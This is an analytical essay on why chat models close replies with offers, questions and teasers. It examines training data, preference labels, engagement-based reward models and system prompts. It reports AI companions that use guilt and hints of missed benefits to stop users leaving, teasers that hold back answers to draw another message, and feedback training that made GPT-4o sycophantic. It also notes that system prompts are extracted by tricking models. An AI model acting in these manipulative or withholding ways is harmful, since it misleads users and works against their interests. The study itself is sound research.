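If a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for a reply's closing line. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute released in 2025, finds passages in a reply that occur word for word in the training data, and does so within seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). For the largest OLMo model at the time, that data came to 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. In one reply, a Tolkien-style story, the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction.

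The tool works well for unusual phrases but badly for stock ones. After finding all the matching passages, it multiplies the frequencies of the words in each to estimate how likely the passage is to occur by chance. It keeps only the least likely passages, 23 of them for a 450-token reply. A passage made up entirely of common words, like most generic invitations, is therefore less likely to be kept than one containing a name or a technical term.

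Even when an invitation passes this step, the tool retrieves at most ten documents containing it, picked at random if there are more. Documents from the later training stages, which include the example conversations, make up only about one in 1,860 of all documents. If an invitation were 100 times as common in those documents as in the rest, they would still account for only 5% of the matches, and there would be a roughly 60% chance that none of the ten came from an example conversation. A user could easily conclude that the invitation came from web pages.

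Offers and teasers are also hard to find by exact matching, because their wording changes with the subject. "Would you like a second list for the children?" may not appear in the training data, even if thousands of examples end with a question that starts "Would you like a second". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with code. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. This was because the test had renamed variables, and each new name broke the match. Searching for grammatical patterns, as Shaib and colleagues did, would catch more of the offers.

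Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that matching training text caused a model's output. Older methods estimate how much each training example influenced a given output, but they need too much computation for trillions of tokens.

Counting the endings in the example conversations would be more informative than a trace. The examples used for OLMo are public, and someone could take the last sentence of every reply and work out what share are offers or generic invitations, and for which kinds of request. The later training data for the model that Liu and colleagues describe is only 1.7 million documents. It mixes example replies with preference data, where each pair includes a rejected reply, so the two would have to be counted separately. The share in the examples could then be compared with that in the finished model's replies. If 20% of the examples ended with an offer and 70% of the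 model's replies did, the examples alone would not explain the model's endings well. No one appears to have published such a count for an open fine-tuning collection.

### The experiment that would settle it

A count would still show only a correlation. To test whether example conversations cause the endings, a developer could train two copies of one base model on the same examples in the same order, but remove the closing questions, offers and invitations from the replies used to train one of them.

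When the closing questions and invitations are removed, the end marker has to come directly after the last sentence of content, or the second copy won't learn to stop there. Clarifying questions should stay, because removing them would also test something else. The edited replies are shorter, so a third copy should train on replies that have lost a sentence of similar length from the middle instead. Otherwise, a difference in endings could reflect a general tendency toward shorter replies.

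All the copies would then answer the same new requests, at several temperatures. If one copy ended 5% of its replies with an offer and another 8%, about 1,050 replies from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference between 5% and 55% would be obvious within a few dozen replies. Training runs also vary by chance, so each version would need to be trained more than once.

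If the endings nearly disappeared from the replies of the model trained on the edited examples, the closing lines in the original examples would be their source at this stage of training. If that model still produced them often, they would have to come from pretraining or from some other feature of the examples, such as a chatty tone that makes an invitation likely to follow. Training more copies of the model with closing lines on 25%, 50% and 75% of the examples would test whether the rate of these endings at temperature 1 follows their rate in the training data, as the training loss implies.

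Giving both copies the same preference training would show whether the difference lasts. If the edited copy started adding closing lines again, cleaning the examples would be wasted effort unless the developer also changed the preference training.

None of the studies above ran this experiment. Gudibande and colleagues changed the amount of imitation data but not its endings. Lin and colleagues came closest, and a version based on their method would need no training. A researcher could delete the three closing sentences from their prompt, run the same base models on the same 1,000 requests, and count how many replies still end with an invitation. That would test what a model copies from examples in its prompt, which may differ from what it learns from training, but it would be an easy first step.

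## Do people's preference labels reward these endings?

Preference labels sometimes reward these endings slightly. In labels collected in 2022, people favored replies with a generic closing question such as "Anything else?". In votes from 2024, replies that ended with a follow-up question lost a little more often than they won. Neither result comes from comparing the same reply with and without its last line, so we don't know how much the endings affected people's choices. Still, training can turn even a slight preference into a large change in how often the model uses an ending.

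### From a slight preference to a habit

Developers commonly fit a reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

When two replies have equal scores, each wins 50% of the time. If two packing lists are identical except that one ends with an offer, and judges pick that one 52.5% of the time, the offer adds 0.1 to the list's score, because σ(0.1) is about 0.525. This would happen if only 5 judges in 100 always chose the list with the offer and the other 95 chose at random.

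A chat model that trains only on these scores could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. A number called β sets the size of that penalty. The best possible trade-off between score and penalty has a simple form:

new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

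The ∝ sign means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the original model ends 30% of its replies with an offer, the bonus is 0.1 and β is 0.05. Replies with an offer get a weight of 0.30 × exp(0.1/0.05) = 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22, and the others keep their weight of 0.70. The new share is 2.22 / (2.22 + 0.70), or about 76%.

| How often judges pick the reply with the ending | Bonus | New share if β = 0.05 | New share if β = 0.5 |
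|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | −0.10 | 5% | 26% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 76% | 34% |
| 54% | 0.16 | 91% | 37% |
| 60% | 0.41 | over 99% | 49% |

Where supervised fine-tuning matches the rate in its examples, preference training multiplies the odds of the ending, so the result depends heavily on β.

The table shows what a small bonus can do if training reaches the best trade-off, the bonus is the same for every request, and replies with and without the ending otherwise score equally well. The effect on a particular model may differ, because training may stop much earlier and a real reward model would probably give an offer a different bonus under a recipe than under a condolence letter.

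### What the labels favor

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for features that distinguish the winning replies, without choosing those features in advance. The datasets include HH-RLHF (2022) and LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors vote between replies from two models. PRISM focuses on contentious topics such as abortion and religion. Another dataset contains Reddit comments, with upvotes as the labels. Movva and colleagues excluded requests with an objectively correct answer, such as math and coding questions.

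They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one reply's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features, which makes each feature more likely to correspond to something a person can recognize. Each collection had 32 features, and about four were active for a typical pair.

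A language model looked at five pairs in which a feature was strong and described the difference in words. Another model applied the description to 300 further pairs, and Movva and colleagues kept only the features whose descriptions held up. Finally, they estimated how well each feature predicted the label:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b × feature + c × difference in word count)

The last term controls for length because judges in many collections prefer longer replies. Without it, a closing offer could look popular only because it makes the reply longer.

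They report each effect as the change in a reply's win rate when it has the feature more strongly than its rival, at equal length. They shuffled the order of the replies, so a change of +8 points means winning roughly 54% of the time instead of 46%. These are the features that bear most directly on questions and offers:

| Collection | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
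|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Generic closing question | +8 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks the user "why" | +4 | 8% |
| HH-RLHF | Explicit offer of help | +1 | 8% |
| PRISM | Follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5 | 27% |
| LMArena | Immediate answer, no clarifying questions | −3 | 25% |
| LMArena | Clarifying questions or caveats before the answer | −4 | 11% |
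| Reddit | Concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | No follow-up questions | −9 | 11% |
| Tulu 3 | Asks for clarification when something is missing or unclear | +4 | 11% |

The generic closing question in HH-RLHF is the feature closest to a ritual ending. Of the 24 features in that collection, 15 have statistically significant effects and only five have a larger effect than this one, so its effect is very probably significant too. A win rate of 54% corresponds to the fourth row of the earlier table, where the share of replies with the ending rises from 30% to 91% if β is 0.05.

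Oddly, though, a closing question gains 8 points and an explicit offer of help only 1. This may be because many of the closing questions appear in replies to users who have just said thank you. HH-RLHF includes multi-turn conversations, and replies that don't acknowledge the user's thanks lose 5 points. Labelers may prefer "You're welcome! Anything else?" because it acknowledges the thanks. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether they would prefer a reply that ends a packing list with the same question. The dataset is public, so anyone could check by reading the pairs.

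The two LMArena effects are small and have opposite signs. Only 7 of the 22 features there are significant, and these two are probably not among them.

All of these results are correlations, as Movva and colleagues stress. A reply with a closing question may also be warmer or more complete than its rival, and the regression only adjusts for length. This is a particular problem in HH-RLHF, where the features together achieve only 30% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% on LMArena. The features therefore miss most of what decided the HH-RLHF labels, and some of what they miss could correlate with closing questions. Even if the questions themselves didn't cause the preference, a reward model can still learn to score them higher.

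Visitors to LMArena tended to vote against replies that refused a request, including requests for harmful content. In another experiment, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on just 1,000 of the pairs where this was clearest and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). They did not try this with closing questions.

The method may also miss many endings. One closing line after a 400-word answer barely changes the text's overall meaning, so it may barely change the embedding. The method found no feature about asking the user anything in two of the collections, Community Alignment and PKU-SafeRLHF. Their judges may still have cared about closing lines, because the replies may rarely have differed in this respect, or the differences may have been too small to detect.

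### A question instead of an answer, or after one

HH-RLHF's labels favor direct advice over clarifying questions, but they also favor closing questions. These preferences are consistent if judges dislike replies that don't give an answer. A traveler who wants a packing list doesn't get one from a reply that consists only of "Is the trip in winter or summer?", but does if the reply gives the list and then adds "Anything else?"

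The human-written Reddit comments show a similar pattern. Direct advice that doesn't ask for clarification gains 31 points, but comments without a follow-up question lose 9. Commenters seem to do best when they answer the question and then ask one of their own, although Movva and colleagues did not test that combination.

PRISM is harder to interpret, because a follow-up question "to clarify or elaborate" could stand alone or come after a full answer.

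In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared voters' preferences with 40 traits of replies, including "ends with a follow-up question". They used 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected between June and August 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which reply in each pair showed a given trait more. Ending with a follow-up question was among the five traits that voters discouraged most.

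The effect is small. Findeis and colleagues measure it with a score they call strength, which works out to the number of pairs in which the reply with the trait won, minus the number in which it lost, divided by all pairs. Closing questions have a strength of −0.03, so replies with them lost about three more times than they won in every hundred pairs. The strength is −0.09 for being more concise and +0.16 for being more verbose.

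We can't tell from this result whether voters disliked offers after a complete answer. A reply that only asks for clarification also ends with a question. Such replies are usually short, and short replies did worse on this site, but Findeis and colleagues did not adjust for length. Suppose that 10 pairs in 100 contain a reply that only asks for clarification, and these replies win 3 times and lose 7. Another 19 pairs contain a reply that makes an offer after a full answer, and these win 10 times and lose 9. Together they have 13 wins and 16 losses, which gives exactly −0.03 even though the replies with offers won slightly more often than they lost.

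In the same study, Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025. The version that competed on Chatbot Arena engaged more actively with the user than the public release, with a strength of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Meta may have expected engagement to win votes, but Findeis and colleagues did not investigate why the versions differed. "Engages with the user" also covers far more than closing lines.

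Besides classifying questions in public chat collections, Borah and colleagues showed 50 people user messages, each with three possible replies, and collected judgments on 230 items. One reply was a direct answer, one contained a question about the task or about continuing, and one contained a curious question, which invites the user to reflect or explore. Participants most often preferred the direct answer and found it more natural. But they more often picked the curious question as the reply that would make them want to keep thinking or asking about the topic. They were more open to questions when the user asked for advice or creative help than when the user asked for an explanation.

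Again, the questions took the place of an answer. Nobody in the study saw a full answer with a question after it.

Preference labels that penalize asking a question instead of answering may already have affected models. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) found that models check for mutual understanding less than people do, for instance by asking what the user meant. Training on current preference data reduced these checks further. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applies sparse autoencoders to six preference datasets, warns that labels disfavoring follow-up questions may lead to undesirable behavior.

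Preference training could therefore lead to both fewer useful clarifying questions and more closing offers, though the evidence is stronger for the first effect. None of these studies isolates an offer or question added after a complete answer.

A researcher could isolate the effect of these endings fairly simply by taking complete answers, adding a closing line to a copy of each, and asking people to choose between the two versions. In some pairs, the added line should be a neutral sentence of the same length, to separate the effect of the ending from the effect of extra words. The researcher should report results separately for offers, generic invitations and teasers, because people may like an offer of a children's list but dislike a hint about a forgotten item.

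The experiment would need many judgments. If people pick the reply with the ending 54% of the time, about 1,200 independent choices give an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. If they pick it 52.5% of the time, the same chance of detection requires about 3,100 choices. Borah and colleagues' 230 items would be too few even if the study had included the right pairs.

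### Do reward models exaggerate what people like?

The calculation with β assumed that the reward model gives an ending exactly the bonus that the labels imply. But in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) show that reward models' preferences can differ greatly from people's. They tested five features of style: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They did not test closing questions, offers or invitations.

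For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite a reply to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore GPT-4o rewrites and differed mainly in the feature. Four reward models scored the pairs, and people also judged 100 pairs per feature, with three judgments per pair.

The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36) and weakly negatively with people's (−0.12).

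Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one reply used a list, judges had chosen that reply 65.5% of the time. In the test pairs, the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They chose replies that agreed with the user slightly less often than people did.

Reward models thus exaggerate some features and not others, so we can't infer how they score these endings. The length result may apply, because a closing line makes a reply longer, but padding every sentence is very different from adding ten words at the end. The tests also used only single messages in English.

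Endings would be easier to test than jargon or vagueness, because testing them requires no rewriting. Anyone with an open reward model could score a few thousand replies, delete their closing lines and score them again. The average difference is the bonus, which can be used directly in the formula with β. Comparing it with people's choices on the same pairs would show whether the bonus is larger than people's own preference for these endings.

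Developers also use language models as judges in place of people, which may make the problem worse. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, three such judges, including GPT-4o, chose the more agreeable version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. On another collection, MultiPref, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo mostly favored the same traits as human judges, but more strongly. The strength of its preference for structured formatting was 0.29, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 for the human judges. If model judges treat a closing offer as a sign of helpfulness, they could also favor it more strongly than people do, but neither study reports a result for this.

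### What judges miss when they see one reply

Most of these labels compare two replies at a single point in a conversation. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, three to five people judged each pair of replies. Even when the conversation had several turns, they compared only the final replies, without seeing what the user would have written next.

This puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because their drawbacks are immediate and any benefit comes later. The Oslo request shows how, using invented scores out of 10. A judge gives 2 to a reply that asks only about the season and 6 to a reply that offers a list for all weathers, so the list is labeled as the better reply. If both conversations continue, the traveler who answers "winter" gets a list that scores 9, while the traveler with the general list has to work out what to leave at home and ends up with a result that scores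 7. The question was the better choice if the effort of answering it takes off less than 2 points, but the label still marks the list as better.

Preference labels can overrate ritual endings. A judge reads "Anything else?" once and doesn't have to respond. Someone who sends twenty messages a day may read it twenty times, and users of the Chorus chat service were annoyed when workers asked it just twice in one session. Labels collected one reply at a time can't capture irritation that builds with repetition. A judge also can't tell whether a teaser would lead to anything useful, and may give the reply credit for information it never provides.

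Research on whole conversations is more favorable to questions. *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* (Huang, Yeomans and colleagues, 2017) found that in live conversations between strangers, including speed dates, people who asked more questions were better liked by their partners, and follow-up questions helped most. *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) varied how often a small-talk chatbot asked questions, along with its repetition, specificity and relevance. People who chatted with it gave clearly better ratings when these settings were well balanced.

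In both cases the conversation itself was the point, so a conversational question served a purpose that it doesn't serve at the end of a packing list. A follow-up question also shows that the speaker listened, because it builds on something the other person said. "Let me know if you need anything else" could follow any reply, so there is little reason to expect it to make people like a chat model more.

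Looking at later turns doesn't necessarily reveal a benefit either. Borah and colleagues followed users for five turns after a model's question and checked whether the users' messages showed curiosity. After curious questions, users showed slightly less curiosity than after other replies for the first three turns, about the same on the fourth, and 1.4 percentage points more on the fifth. They call this encouraging, but a difference that small, from 1,861 judged turns spread over the five positions, could easily be chance. Their separate comparison of matched pairs found more curiosity in the next message.

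Rewards that count later turns would credit a clarifying question for the better answer it leads to, but someone still has to judge that answer. Borah and colleagues cite research on teaching in which students preferred methods that felt more effective even though they learned less from them. A student who prefers the solution to a question about their reasoning might give the same label at the end of the conversation as at the start.

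## Does training on user engagement encourage these endings?

Training on engagement could encourage these endings, and it explains teasers better than it explains lines such as "Let me know if you need anything else." But no public evidence shows that it has done so in a general-purpose assistant. People who blame engagement usually combine three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
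|---|---|
| Closing questions make conversations longer | An experiment that randomly shows users the same replies with or without the closing line and counts their later messages |
| A company trains its model on a signal that rises with conversation length | The company's own account of its training signals, or internal documents |
| That training caused the endings | Two versions of a model, trained with and without the signal, and a count of the endings in each |

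Closing questions could double the number of messages in a company's chats even if the company never used message counts in training. If a company does train on message counts, its model might already have learned its closing lines from example conversations.

Longer conversations aren't necessarily better or worse for the user. When a user replies "yes" to a closing offer, the conversation gets longer whether the offer led to something useful or the model had split one answer into two.

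### Choosing replies that keep people talking

The most direct public test comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) labels replies by what users did next instead of asking judges to compare them. In the simplest version, a reply gets a 1 if the user sent another message and a 0 if the conversation ended there.

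This label would penalize a good answer to the Oslo request. A complete packing list gets a 0 if the traveler reads it and leaves, but a list that ends with "There is one item most visitors forget" gets a 1 if the traveler asks which one. Irvine and colleagues also tried requiring more than one further message. Two worked better than one, and going beyond two didn't help.

They trained reward models on these labels and left the chatbot's weights unchanged. For each user message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Selection alone can make an ending much more common. Suppose one candidate in five ends with a question and the reward model always scores those candidates highest. The user then sees a closing question 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time. With 16 candidates, the figure is 97%.

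In live tests, Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned users to a chatbot with or without a reward model. A reward model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether the user would continue increased user messages per session by about 51%. A separate 30-day test compared three things the reward model could predict. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies users regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
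|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether users would reject a reply barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention about twice as much as predicting whether they would continue. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so part of that gap could be due to chance. Still, a company that wants people to come back next month may do better by avoiding bad replies than by prolonging each chat.

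Irvine and colleagues did not report how often the chosen replies ended with a question. They mention the number of questions only in a list of measures that other researchers use. The longer conversations could have come from closing questions, livelier stories or fewer dull replies, especially since the chatbot had been fine-tuned on novels. Adding a one-second delay also shortened conversations by 3%. Comparing two chatbots that differ in several ways therefore can't isolate the effect of how their replies end.

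The paper is also a company's account of its own product, and in a few places it still has an "X" where a number should be. But the main tests were large and randomized, so they are good evidence that selecting for continuation lengthens conversations on an entertainment app.

Irvine and colleagues released their models, conversations and labels, so someone could delete the closing question from a few thousand replies and see whether the reward model's scores fall. That would show whether this kind of label favors closing questions, but not whether the questions themselves kept people talking.

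### Appeals to stay after a goodbye

Companion apps are a more extreme example. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a GPT model chat with each companion as the user and then send a farewell. They collected 200 replies from each of six platforms, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. Two coders sorted them by hand into six kinds of manipulation.

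Some replies hint at a benefit the user will miss by leaving, and others imply that leaving hurts the chatbot. Replies may also press the user to answer a question, or carry on as if the user had not said goodbye.

These replies differ from an ordinary offer mainly in what the user has just said. A traveler who has received a packing list might want a second list for the children, and can easily ignore the offer. A user who says goodbye has made clear that they want to stop, and the apps' replies make that harder. "There is one item most visitors forget" is a teaser at the end of a packing list, and the same sentence after "Thanks, bye" would fit the tactic of hinting at a missed benefit.

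Since a GPT model played the user, the 1,200 replies show what the apps write but not how people react to it. They also don't show why the apps write this way. A company might train its companions on engagement, instruct them to keep users from leaving, or simply have them play affectionate characters, who in fiction often beg someone to stay.

### What EUDAIMONIA counts as a hook

EUDAIMONIA tests for nine behaviors, including engagement hooks. Huang and colleagues send each model an opening message with no system prompt, so any hooks in the replies probably come from training and not from instructions added at deployment. Claude Opus 4.6 then checks the exchange against a list of eight patterns, and a reply counts as a hook if it matches at least one.

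The list includes withholding information that the model could give at once, as teasers do. It also includes guilt ("I thought you forgot about me"), prompts such as "Play now and find out!", affectionate sign-offs after a factual question, and invitations to return with no concrete task behind them, such as "Feel free to reach out anytime". None of these count if the user asked for a companion or a chatty friend.

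It is fair to count "Feel free to reach out anytime" as a sign of an unneeded ending, because it is a generic invitation and a user who wanted to return would do so without it. The line may also matter more in this benchmark than at the end of a packing list, because many of the benchmark's messages are personal and some come from lonely or distressed people.

The line is much weaker evidence that a model's replies are aimed at keeping people engaged, because the model could have learned it from business emails. Yet it counts as much as a reply that makes the user feel guilty for being away. The list of eight patterns can also miss the endings that many users complain about. For example, an offer of a children's packing list doesn't clearly match any of the patterns, because it proposes a concrete task. Separate figures for each pattern would make the results much more useful here.

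Huang and colleagues say that a violation marks a behavior linked to risk, but they don't claim that a single violating reply harms anyone.

The judges also disagree about hooks more than about most other behaviors. Two human annotators gave the same answer on 19 of 20 replies. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the annotators 82.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%. Across the full set, Claude Opus 4.6 found hooks in 49.3% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 79.3%. Small changes to the user's message reversed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, the highest rate for any behavior, although those comparisons came from only two original messages.

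In the first release, in May 2026, Huang and colleagues reported results for 22 models, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall rate. They later added four models from September 2026 and a second test using later turns of real conversations. These are some of the results, with all nine behaviors combined:

| Model | Checks failed on opening messages | Checks failed in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
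| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |

The longer conversations give a model several chances to fail each check, which accounts for part of the increase. Hooks also make up a larger share of the checks there, 26% compared with 16% on opening messages, possibly because later turns include more natural stopping points, where a model might invite the user to come back.

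Grok-4.7 had the lowest rate of hooks, more than 50 percentage points below the worst model's. Claude Opus 4.6 produced hooks in 36.3% of the relevant replies, or 34.1% with the largest reasoning budget. A gap this large between models means that hooks are avoidable. But Huang and colleagues have no data on which companies trained on engagement, so we can't tell from the ranking whether such training caused the gap.

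### What OpenAI has said about its signals

OpenAI has said more than most companies about how it uses feedback, because it had to explain why an update to GPT-4o flattered people. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025), the company wrote that it teaches its models partly through signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It said that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

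OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also wrote that user feedback can favor more agreeable replies, but it did not mention closing questions or offers.

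OpenAI has trained on thumbs-up clicks, but these don't necessarily rise with conversation length. Chai's tests suggest that the link is weak. When Irvine and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether a reply would get at least two or three stars out of four, conversations became about 9% to 10% longer. Predicting four stars gave a gain of 1.2%, well within the margin of error. Training on whether the user continued the conversation had much larger effects. Thumbs-up clicks in ChatGPT may behave differently, since people use it for more than entertainment.

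The timing also counts against thumbs data as the original cause. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that this was the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on these clicks. Users were already complaining about closing invitations in March 2023, so a reward added in 2025 can't have started the habit, though it could have made it more common. OpenAI may have used the clicks in some other way before 2025, and its April post describes them as part of its normal training.

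Engagement can also influence a model without being part of its training. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their clicks, their choices between replies, and "usage patterns". The company doesn't say what those patterns include. If they include message counts, a version that ends more replies with an offer might do better in the test and be more likely to launch. OpenAI launched the April update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, even though some expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

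OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about "time spent or clicks". It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. According to elDiarioAR, OpenAI said of its advertising plans that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

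If these statements are accurate, OpenAI does not aim for longer sessions. But they describe goals and don't list the training signals or their weights. They also don't rule out OpenAI favoring models that bring people back. The Chai results on retention show that such models need not prolong each conversation, though a teaser that brought someone back the next day would also improve retention.

### Money, and the other explanations

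Many users came to believe from the teasers of March 2026 that OpenAI was after their attention. elDiarioAR quotes several who linked the new endings to the company's plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT. One thought the last line was reserved for ads, and another thought OpenAI wanted better engagement figures to show advertisers. The article adds that OpenAI had committed to more than $1.3 trillion in computing costs through 2033, while its annual revenue at the time was at most $25 billion. OpenAI did not reply to the outlet's questions about the teasers.

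This gives OpenAI a plausible motive but doesn't show what the company did. The incentive is also not clear-cut, because every extra message costs money to answer. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee and sends more messages is less profitable unless the extra use makes them more likely to keep paying. An advertising business gains more directly from extra messages. OpenAI announced a fix for the teasers within two weeks of the launch, which is consistent with either an unwanted side effect or a deliberate choice that the company dropped after complaints.

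Models could also learn these endings without being trained on engagement. They can copy closing lines from example conversations. Developers may add offers to help people who don't know what to ask next, which would fit OpenAI's aim of making GPT-4o better at guiding conversations in its April 2025 update. The people who write example replies may add a friendly question because they expect raters to like it. They could be right, since some preference labels from 2022 favor generic closing questions.

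A developer could also encourage these endings while trying to fix a different problem. elDiarioAR reports that OpenAI said GPT-5.3 Instant, the model with the teasers, would reduce unnecessary dead ends in conversations. The company may mostly have meant needless refusals, but a model that learns to avoid dead ends might also learn to end every reply with a question or invitation.

These explanations fit some endings better than others. Imitation is enough to explain "Let me know if you need anything else", which people often write. The wish to help unsure users explains specific offers, such as a children's packing list, but then offers should be more common after vague requests than after precise ones, a difference that ritual endings don't show.

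Teasers are harder to explain without training on engagement. Someone writing a model answer to help a traveler has no reason to hide the forgotten item, and a user who doesn't know what to ask would be better off with the answer. A training signal that rewards getting another message from the user favors this kind of withholding. The main alternative explanation is pretraining, because the web is full of headlines that withhold information in the same way. But that doesn't explain why users noticed so many more teasers after one model launch. Something in that model's later training or instructions probably brought the pattern out, and OpenAI has not said what it was.

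OpenAI may already have much of what it needs to test whether rewarding a model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings changes how its replies end. The company says it often tests individual training changes separately before combining them into an update. If it kept a version of GPT-4o trained with this reward and a matching version trained without it, it could give both the same few thousand requests and count the offers, invitations and teasers that end their replies. A clear difference would show that the reward changes endings, at least in that model. OpenAI could then run both versions with and without their closing lines for randomly chosen users to see whether those lines lengthen conversations.

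## How much comes from instructions given at deployment?

In some apps, instructions could account for most of these endings. A system prompt reported for Google's Gemini instructs the model to end with an offer whenever one is relevant, so we can learn little about the model's training from offers in that app. For OpenAI's models, instructions are probably only part of the cause, because OpenAI says a current model proposes next steps even for developers who write their own system prompts. No one appears to have published a comparison that measures how much instructions contribute in either case.

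### Same model, same requests, different prompts

To separate the effect of training from that of the system prompt, a researcher can send the same requests to the same model with no system prompt, with the app's prompt, and with only a ban on closing questions, offers and invitations. The share of replies with such an ending might then look like one of these rows (all figures invented):

| No system prompt | App's prompt | Ban only | Likely explanation |
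|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | The app's prompt brings the endings out |
| 60% | 60% | 3% | Training produces them, and an instruction can stop them |
| 60% | 60% | 45% | Training produces them, and an instruction does little |
| 60% | 20% | 3% | Training produces them, and the app's prompt holds many of them back |

In the last case, app users would see few closing questions or invitations and might think the model didn't tend to add them. A developer using the same model without the prompt would see three times as many.

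Instructing a model not to end with questions or invitations tests how easily the habit can be suppressed, but this alone can't identify the habit's source, because the instruction may work whatever the source.

A further run should use neutral text about as long as the app's prompt. In *HumanAgencyBench*, almost any addition to the request made Claude 3.5 Sonnet ask fewer clarifying questions, so the app's prompt might change how replies end regardless of what it says about endings. A more precise test would delete only the line about endings from the app's prompt.

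In its tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the claude.ai app with the API without a system prompt, and found that the safety instructions in the app's prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. Researchers could count closing questions and invitations in the same two setups.

OpenAI's models may receive a system prompt even when the developer doesn't write one. Willison reported that GPT-5 seemed to have a hidden system prompt even through the API, separate from the developer's own. He could not confirm the leaked text of this prompt but suspected it was accurate. The text sets a default level of detail, which could affect whether a reply continues after the answer.

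### Reported prompts that request a closing line

*Accidentally Uncovering the Gemini Flash 3 System Prompt* quotes the Gemini instruction as "End with a next step you can do for the user". The model should offer a single, well-focused next step "whenever relevant", starting with words such as "Would you like me to ...". If the model treats nearly every request as relevant, nearly every reply will end with an offer, and to the user this will look just like a trained habit.

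The prompts reported for OpenAI's models in spring 2025 are milder. A collection by elder-plinius (2025) includes one dated 16 April for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. It instructs the model to ask relevant questions, show genuine curiosity and, if natural, ask a follow-up question.

A text dated 3 May 2025 and circulated as GPT-4o's prompt tells the model to ask "a general, single-sentence follow-up question when natural", and no more than one unless the user wants more. A general question is unlikely to be a useful clarifying question, which has to address a specific gap in the request. The text also warns against flattery, so if the text is genuine, OpenAI was trying to stop one kind of ingratiating behavior while still asking for a closing question.

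People usually get these texts by tricking a model into reciting its instructions, and the model may garble or invent some of them. Matching copies can also come from the same source. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares GPT-4o prompts taken from elder-plinius, also the source of the o3 text, so their similarity to that text is not independent confirmation.

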